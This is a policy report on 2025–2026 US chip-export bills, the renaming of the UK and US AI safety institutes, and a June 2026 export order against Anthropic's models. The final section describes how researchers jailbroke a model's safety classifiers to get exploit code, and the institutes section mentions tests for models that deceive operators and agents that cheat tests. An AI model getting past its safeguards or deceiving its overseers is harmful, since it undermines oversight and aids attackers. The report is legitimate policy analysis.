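Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor the stock, so that buyers cannot smuggle them to China. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, filed in June sets a deadline of one year after the bill becomes law (House Rules Committee, 2026). It would also have Commerce consider whether it could relax the limits on some countries for chips that carry the new safeguards.

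The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, which the United States cannot control by itself because Dutch and Japanese companies produce many of them. American officials would first negotiate with the main allies. After the negotiating period, the administration would have to apply American controls directly to foreign companies.

An earlier draft would have banned ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, from servicing restricted machines it had already sold to China. According to Eastland, the version the negotiators cleared lets companies service such machines with American permission.

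The House has passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act. It would let Commerce require a licence for remote use of controlled equipment if that use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A law of this kind would make Commerce's November 2026 rule on rented chips harder to challenge in court. The OVERWATCH version cleared for the defence bill also contains limits on remote access, which Eastland says Senator Dave McCormick supports.

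### Eighteen months or permanent

Reports disagree about how long OVERWATCH would keep the best chips from China. Lau and colleagues described the draft circulated in November as a permanent ban. Eastland, writing after the negotiators had cleared the bill, says it blocks Blackwell-class chips for "at least 18 months". Her account is the better guide to what Congress will vote on because it is later and covers the version the leaders agreed to.

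The earlier texts suggest how the ban on top-tier chips could accurately be described as either permanent or two years long. They set no end date for it, but they let Commerce change the definition of a top-tier chip starting 24 months after the strategy report. Commerce could then raise the threshold until Blackwells fell below it, if a committee of the relevant agencies agreed and the change would not harm national security.

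In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Sen. Jim Banks's office, said that the Senate version had shortened the ban from two years to 18 months. If the negotiators only changed 24 months to 18 in that clause, the ban would have no end date and officials could still relax it after 18 months. This is an inference from earlier drafts, and the final wording could differ.

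On 3 December the negotiators had not yet released the final defence bill, though Eastland's sources expected them to do so within days. Neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland mentions only Blackwell-class chips, so it is unclear whether the freeze on H200 licences survived.

### Who voted for the bills, and who opposed them

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved OVERWATCH in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with little opposition from either party. It had started as a Republican bill. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists six original cosponsors besides Mast, all Republicans. By April the Senate version had three sponsors from each party, including Tom Cotton, one of the most hawkish Republicans, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee. The Foreign Affairs Committee also approved the other two bills with support from both parties.

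The defence bill itself has been much more partisan. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, with six Democrats voting for it and seven Republicans against, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate from starting debate, in a vote of 50 to 46, because they objected to the war with Iran and to the cost. Many Democrats were therefore helping to write the chip provisions while voting against the bill meant to carry them. Republican leaders need some Democratic votes to end debate in the Senate, and including chip curbs that Warren wants may make those votes easier to get.

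The final tally is also limited evidence of support for the chip rules, because a senator may vote for the defence bill to raise military pay. The committee vote is better evidence, although members of Foreign Affairs probably care more about China than the average member of Congress.

The opposition came mostly from the companies that would lose sales. Nvidia and AMD argued that controls help Chinese chipmakers. An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking chips was untested and perhaps technically impossible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can report where the chips are.

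Chipmaking equipment companies have a large stake in the MATCH Act. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. The softer rule on servicing was a small victory for the equipment companies.

Some conservatives also objected. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to leave the curbs out of the NDAA to avoid harming the American chip industry. The Chinese embassy in Washington said the bills would cause "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

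The administration had taken no public position by July. It had less reason to fight over Blackwells than over H200s, because Trump has repeatedly said he does not want China to have Blackwells.

### What had changed by December 2026

Several things changed between the two attempts, most obviously the Nvidia scandal, but the order of events shows that the scandal cannot explain everything. On 29 October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and was under investigation for smuggling some of them to China. China denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

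Jensen Huang admitted an affair with her on 8 November and resigned four days later. Nvidia lost roughly a trillion dollars in market value within days. The board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed its members to do so.

By then the chip bills had been advancing for most of a year. The 42 to 2 vote came nine months before the scandal, and in July the managers of the Senate defence bill included all three measures in their package of amendments.

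The scandal may still have mattered. In 2025 the Senate had also included a chip measure, but negotiators dropped it at the final stage. The position looked much the same in the summer of 2026, because the version the House passed in July contained nothing comparable to the Senate's proposed ban. Eastland notes that the White House usually lobbies for changes at the last stage. In November, however, the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions.

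The scandal made Nvidia less persuasive at exactly this point. In December 2025, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had already said that he did not regard Huang as "an objective, credible source" on sales to China, but other Republicans had called their meeting with him productive. Exactly a year later, Huang testified in public before the same committee. Tim Scott, its Republican chairman, told him that he could join "the cleanup crew or the cover-up crew", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Shortly before he opened the hearing, Scott had given the three bills the last approval they needed.

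Huang had also stopped disputing the premise. He told the senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". According to the Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China but denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was doing this. When Banks reminded him that he had called the GAIN AI Act "detrimental" to the United States, Huang said he did not recall saying so. Banks also accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to oppose the bill.

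In 2025, members of Congress argued largely about possible sales. By late November 2026, the licence records let them name the Chinese companies whose purchases the administration had approved, which gave them something specific to object to.

Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, testified behind closed doors on 2 December. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that, according to the committee's summary, Commerce had shown Nvidia the conditions it planned to put on H200 sales. Nvidia sent them to Alibaba and ByteDance for comment, and Teter then explained the Chinese companies' position to American officials. It is not clear whether Commerce changed anything as a result.

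These disclosures helped the bills, but the bills' supporters were partly responsible for them. Mast, who sponsored OVERWATCH, leads the committee that summarised Teter's testimony, and he chose to release the licence records while the defence bill was under negotiation. Outside advocates cannot create this kind of pressure by choosing a better argument, because it depends on a committed sponsor in the right position.

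The election of 3 November is the hardest change to assess. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and their leaders promised to investigate both Nvidia and the administration. Nvidia, which had relied on its friendship with the Republican president, began looking for Democratic lobbyists.

But there is little sign that voters were thinking about chip exports. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says data centres were a major concern and that voters passed more than forty ballot measures to restrict them. The election and the scandal also came within the same two weeks, so nobody can tell from the outcome how much each contributed.

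OVERWATCH also threatened Nvidia's current income less than GAIN AI had seemed to when the H200 decision was still open. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China and was telling investors not to expect revenue from the country, though it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. A ban on Blackwells would block sales it had little prospect of making while Trump was president. The sponsors had also compromised on the length of the ban and on servicing machines.

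### The part that framing played

The national security framing hardly changed. In 2025 Senator Pete Ricketts defended the SAFE Chips Act by saying that denying Beijing the best chips was "essential to our national security". When Mast introduced OVERWATCH two weeks later, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that also supports AI safety rules, endorsed it, calling AI chips "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*).

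The same argument was made in both years, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The comparison is flawed, though, because GAIN AI and OVERWATCH are different rules. Giving American buyers priority is more of an economic measure than banning exports, and it may have sounded less urgent.

The Chip Security Act is a closer comparison. Huizenga filed a version of it in August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025), but it did not become law that year. It too would have had officials study ways to stop misuse of exported chips, including their effect on performance and the risk that they would create new vulnerabilities. Sixteen months later, a very similar proposal with the same sponsor and the same security argument was in line for the final defence bill.

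The national security framing may still have been necessary. Senate leaders could put an export ban into a defence bill because they already regarded chips as a defence matter, and sponsors could attract both Cotton and Warren, who agree on little else. An executive's affair with a customer would ordinarily be a matter for the company's board and shareholders, but this one became a reason to change export law because Congress had spent four years treating Nvidia's chips as a strategic asset.

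Opponents also argued from competition with China, because Huang's warning about Huawei was a claim about how the United States could win. The White House accepted that claim in 2025. By late 2026 no one had refuted it, and the strategy report that OVERWATCH requires would have to examine it, but the committees had lost confidence in Huang, its most effective advocate.

The three bills concern who may buy chips. None would require an American developer to test a model, report an accident or slow down. Separate proposals in Congress would do that. If the defence bill becomes law, the security argument will have led to a statute that binds Nvidia, ASML and their customers, and that future presidents cannot repeal without Congress. Presidents could still approve another H200 sale without Congress if the final text keeps the drafts' system of notices and certificates for the lower tier.

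## How the British and American AI safety institutes dropped the word safety

After Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments began to examine AI models as well as the chips behind them. Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute that month to test advanced models. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name, and Britain replaced it with "security". Both institutes kept testing for many of the same dangers, so they show what happens when a government keeps an activity but changes its argument for it.

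### Two remits with room for ethics

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four subjects for testing. Under "dual-use capabilities", testers would measure how far a model helps someone commit cyber crime, acquire weapons or run a disinformation campaign. "Societal impacts" covers discrimination, biased reasoning, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. Testers would also try to break the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. Finally, they would look for signs that people might lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

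In the same document, the government defined "AI safety" as understanding and preventing any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. It defined "AI security" as only protecting AI systems from attack or theft. By those definitions, testing whether a model can help make a chemical weapon is safety work, even though the government later renamed it security.

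Ethical concerns had lower priority from the start. For the Bletchley summit, the UK government chose to focus on misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, bias and discrimination to other international bodies and to each country's own policies. But Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit for the prime minister, told a UK Parliament committee that unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. The government also promised, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control.

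The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. The AI institute's remit covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

The U.S. institute's security work was well under way before Donald Trump returned to office. In July 2024 NIST published draft guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models. That November the Commerce Department announced the TRAINS taskforce, in which the institute would work with the National Security Agency and the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments on testing models.

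### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit in the series and called it the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the American vice president, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" there. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing statement, which discussed AI ethics.

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, treats Paris as part of a wider change. In June 2025, two years after drawing up a code of conduct full of precautions, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety".

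Kraus gives the Trump administration much of the responsibility but shows that other factors contributed. France had begun planning its summit before the American election. In late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing European rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect the French developer Mistral. Companies had also lobbied, and AI had begun to make money.

On this account, economic opportunity rather than security displaced safety in Paris. Talk of safety was no longer respectable, so a government that wanted to keep testing models needed a different argument, and Britain had one ready within days.

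### What each government kept, dropped and added

| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June and July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse; research on loss of control | Tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse; voluntary agreements with developers |
| Dropped | Bias and discrimination | Risks to individual rights |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse; an instruction to test models from any country | Evaluations of Chinese models; resistance to foreign regulation |

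Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, saying it would match what most people expected of such a body. He said its staff were scientists, not politicians, and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images, and the institute would assess dual-use science with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory.

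The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, as saying that it had focused on security from the start. Neither claim fits the founding document well, which made discrimination part of one of its four subjects and suggested building tools to find bias in training data. The claims better describe what the staff had mostly been doing, if the summit's priorities are any guide.

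The British government still included loss of control among the risks it now called "security", although that danger doesn't require an enemy. Kyle told the Munich audience that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic", and he cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from". He did not name China in that instruction, but he had opened his speech with the surprise DeepSeek had caused a few weeks earlier. Britain would share the results with its allies but not with the public.

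The American institute followed on 3 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", then promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". The next day, Carvao (2025) called the language somewhat contradictory.

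Lutnick's complaint matters for anyone who hopes to get a rule past a hostile government by calling it security, because he evidently suspected his predecessors of doing that.

CAISI kept much the same testing work as before. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" seems to favour dangers that a laboratory can already measure, and CAISI's list of duties does not mention loss of control. Its new duties were to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for backdoors and covert foreign influence in them, report on the state of international competition, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

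FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that its primary role was "more or less the same".

Neither announcement included a budget or staff numbers. In 2023 Britain had said that, after an initial £100 million, it would keep the institute's annual funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030 if the institute still needed that much. Kyle claimed in Munich that Britain had the largest government team in the world working on AI's capabilities and risks. In Washington, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed CAISI's focus on evaluations but said lawmakers still had to give it enough resources and authority.

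### The Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI a long list of tasks. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, describes how poorly anyone understands the inner workings of frontier models. The plan proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency with CAISI's help, on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control of AI systems and robustness against attack. The stated reason is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, "where lives are at stake".

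Researchers who worry about losing control of AI had wanted such work for years, but the administration adopted it for other reasons. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) puts another section, on federal evaluation of the national security risks of frontier models, first among the plan's promising ideas. The plan says these risks may be novel and may arrive soon.

The same plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The instruction may reflect what the administration assumed "AI safety" people had been writing more than what the framework contains.

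The plan kept some tests for bias. It called for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points and for censorship, and for the government to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Before 2025, bias in these documents mostly meant that a system might treat some people unfairly, but in the plan it means that a system might express political views the government objects to.

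### Whether the word protected the tests

Security language may have saved the American institute's technical work. The institute grew out of Biden's executive order on AI, but it survived and kept its partners after Trump cancelled the order and his vice president mocked safety in Paris. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

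Jess Whittlestone, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, makes the case for this approach in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*. She recommends policies that reduce AI risks and also serve a goal the government already has, such as government testing, which tells a country what outside threats AI might bring. She says the second purpose must be real, and warns against smuggling in safety measures under false pretences. Testing easily meets this condition, because the National Security Agency would want to know whether a model can write malware whatever the institute was called.

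That also weakens the reading as a causal explanation. The institute already had its military and intelligence partners in 2024, under the old name, so the new administration could have made the security argument without renaming it. The institute also had other supporters. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, urged the administration to build on the institute because it evaluated models "with broad industry support". Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government and gave it the job of resisting foreign regulators. Both would please the companies it tests, and their support might have been enough on its own.

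The threat to the institute probably came from its association with race, gender and misinformation. Kraus describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is a polite name for left-wing social policy, and he quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who in April 2025 linked one nonprofit's safety standards to "Biden-era censorship". If Cruz's objection was the dangerous one, dropping bias did more to save the institute than adding security did, although both changes came in one announcement.

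The reading fits Britain less well, because Kyle's government was not hostile to testing. It may have changed the name to avoid hostility from Washington. The institute depends on American companies for access to most of the leading models, and a body with "safety" in its name looked vulnerable after Vance's speech. This is a guess, since Kyle did not give it as a reason.

### Harms that the new names leave out

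Some harms to citizens stayed in view after the renaming, though the other reading is that it removed them. Britain gave fraud and child abuse images more attention than before, and in Munich Kyle described criminals who had stolen $25 million by impersonating officials on a video call. These harms have a culprit to catch, but there may be none when a company buys a faulty model that marks down job applicants of one race.

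That distinction does not explain everything, because Britain kept studying the risk of a model escaping control, which has no criminal behind it either. Severity explains more. Kyle defended the new focus as being on "the most serious" risks, and he could also argue that scientists can measure whether a model deceives its operators without first settling a political argument about fairness. That defence is reasonable as far as it goes, but somebody still has to measure unfairness, and choosing not to is also a political decision.

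Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that his department was dealing with bias through other work. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which aims to make adoption safe and responsible. Both may be useful, but as he described them, neither would give government scientists early access to a frontier model to test it for discrimination, which the 2023 document had provided for.

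It is less clear that the security argument pushed these harms out. The American plan removed them in the name of free speech, and the British minister said that judging bias was not a scientist's job. Neither government argued that discrimination was too small a threat to the nation. But the security name gave both a remit that no longer included the subject, and a later minister who wanted it back would have to change the institute's purpose again and explain why.

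### Whether security language lowers the bar

The AI Now Institute is a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Its paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that talk of an arms race leads governments to accept more dangerous AI systems than they would otherwise tolerate.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, asked how much risk the public would accept from a new technology. He answered with a risk threshold, a level of danger above which somebody must act. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr thought engineers should supply the figures and a democratic society should choose the threshold. He observed that armies and autocracies care mostly about total losses to the state, while democracies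 also count the harm to each individual.

No public body has gone through this process for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and AI safety organisations have instead set their own tolerances, which they justify by the race with China and by speculative "existential" risks. In engineering, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that in AI, such terms now cover claims that nobody can verify. Armed forces then adopt models that would have failed the older standards, which leaves the country less secure, even though security was the reason for adopting them.

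The two institutes are only a partial test of the argument. Neither has ever set a threshold for acceptable risk, so renaming them could not have lowered one. The British government wrote in 2023 that its evaluations were not pass-or-fail tests and that it would not declare any system safe. The lack of a threshold supports the first half of the argument, that no accountable body has decided how much risk is acceptable, but it is little evidence for or against the second half.

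There is also little sign of looser testing. NIST has since published work on the statistical validity of evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after release, and CAISI has written about AI agents that cheat in tests. If anything, the methods have become more careful. But the test results would show how much danger officials are willing to accept, and many of those results are secret. Kyle said Britain could not discuss its findings on foreign models in public, and the American agreements of 2026 allow testing in classified settings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Khlaaf and Myers West are right about these two bodies, which is itself a drawback of the security argument.

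The evidence is better for the armed forces, which are their main concern. Kraus notes that NATO's 2025 plan to put new technologies into use within 24 months accepts "some acquisition and procedural risks" as a necessary part of rapid adoption. The American Action Plan is mixed evidence because it urges faster adoption of AI but also treats the unpredictability of models as a reason for more research before commanders depend on them.

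Their argument would not support going back to the old names. They object to "AI safety", as companies and research groups use the term, at least as strongly as they object to the arms race. They would also want elected representatives to choose the threshold a testing body uses, whatever that body is called.

### What either body can demand in late 2026

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost word for word the duties that Lutnick gave the center in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". This suggests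 that renaming an agency changes little unless someone also rewrites its tasks, as Lutnick did in the first renaming.

The center now routinely evaluates Chinese models. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. It has also published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems, a subject close to the dangers that its remit does not name. The latest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out for public comment on 24 November. "Uplift" is the extra help that a model gives someone compared with the tools they already have. The British institute was already using this idea in its tests when it was still called the AI Safety Institute.

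Neither institute can compel a developer to do anything. When Britain founded its institute, it said that the body "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Kyle repeated the point in Munich, saying that testing was no barrier to market access. Kraus reports that the government kept delaying AI legislation in the first half of 2025. By late 2026 the institute still relied on companies' consent. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* says that the American institute is "not empowered to publish regulations", though its findings might prompt action by agencies that are.

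A company that signs an agreement can give the testers an unreleased model, be told that it helps people make pathogens, and release it anyway without breaking any of the testers' rules. Most would probably hesitate, since a developer that ignored a warning would look very bad if something then went wrong. CAISI says that its agreements drive "voluntary product improvements". A company can also choose not to sign an agreement.

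CAISI comes closest to having leverage over AI companies through government purchasing. An agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, lets CAISI support the evaluation of models during procurement, and an agency can decline to buy a model that does badly. This would affect only companies that want federal customers, and only the model versions they sell to the government.

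Congress may look at the American body again in 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to ask how its mission has changed over its two renamings, and whether recent leadership and staff changes have affected its capacity and independence. The firm also expects questions about bias testing, especially where a model's bias matches what a foreign government wants people to believe.

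## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone. The American government had never before limited the release of a frontier model. CAISI, which is part of the department, cannot stop a company from releasing a model, but the department was able to act under the 2018 export control act. It did so about a day after Amazon told officials of a flaw.

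### What the models could do

In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos to a small group of American companies. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that it could find previously unknown security flaws and combine them into a working attack without human help. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, twelve companies, and later about forty more, used Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them.

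On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. Its main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would usually reach only harmless work. A technique for getting past such protections is called a jailbreak. The worst kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic said testers had not found one for Fable 5.

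Nobody in the dispute denied that Mythos would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The disagreement was about whether a Fable user could access the same abilities.

### From a phone call to an order

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was handling the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

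According to Anthropic, officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", which shut its models out of military contracts. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, to use Mythos. According to the report, Anthropic then added about fifty more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export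 controls before Fable came out, so Amazon's report may have set off a decision that some officials already wanted.

### The legal power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies. This one cited the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

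Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. One is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach foreign military intelligence. The other is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that section before.

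Neither ground fits easily. The regulation concerns a list of countries, but the order covered every foreign national, so even a Canadian programmer needed a licence. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, since a Fable user types a request and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this a "release" of technology, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

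The government could reply that rivals can copy a model through its answers. In distillation, a developer asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But ordinary software poses a similar risk. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the export rules do not count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

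Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the order more defensible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might be controlled technology. He added that this argument would justify cutting off all foreigners only if Fable's filters did not work, and whether they worked was the point in dispute.

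No court settled the question. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case in early July, after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

### What remains in dispute

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after he refused. An official told Axios these conversations went on for hours early on Friday. Anthropic's side describes a call at one o'clock with no details of the threat. It also says the government had tested Fable before release, and one person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved it.

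Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and reported that all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company stands to benefit from that result. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her and said the researchers had asked only the questions that ordinary defenders ask.

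The government's evidence is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting their view fairly, the government's own specialists don't seem to have shared the concern behind the order, or at least not for long.

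Amazon's reason for testing Fable is also unclear. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had acted on its own, and an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's views.

Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and officials had no plans to restrict other companies' models. One official told Axios this was because no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's earlier blacklisting of Anthropic. A federal judge in California ruled in August that it was retaliation for the company's public criticism (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*), while a divided appeals court panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).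 Neither ruling was about the June order, and Lutnick's motives may have been mixed.

### How access returned

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the first talks failed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day.

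Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. It had already been doing some of this for nearly two years.

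The sources don't show which of these persuaded Lutnick. Officials had reportedly insisted at first on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic says is probably impossible for any model. The officials settled for a fix for one known bypass technique and a promise of cooperation.

### A power without published criteria

For years, members of Congress had introduced AI safety bills without giving the government the power to block a dangerous model. Ten days before the letter, the president had issued an executive order that let developers voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release, and the White House had said it was not imposing mandatory licensing. Then one official restricted a model already on sale. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this a licensing regime, though "not the one anyone asked for."

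Security law thus bound an American developer in June, which the chip controls had never done, though the order applied to only one company and lasted eighteen days. The case is better evidence that an existing statute is useful than that the security argument is persuasive. Lutnick did not have to win a vote, and he could not have sent the same letter about a model that discriminated against job applicants.

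The department acted quickly, but it published no criteria for deciding which models were too dangerous and no requirements for getting a licence. Anthropic had no hearing, and the 2018 act leaves little room to challenge such decisions in court. In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his standards, his evidence and the name of whoever would decide on restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether he had followed the consultation procedure that the act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later answered that "is informed" letters do not need formal agreement from other departments, which does not settle what the emerging-technology section requires.

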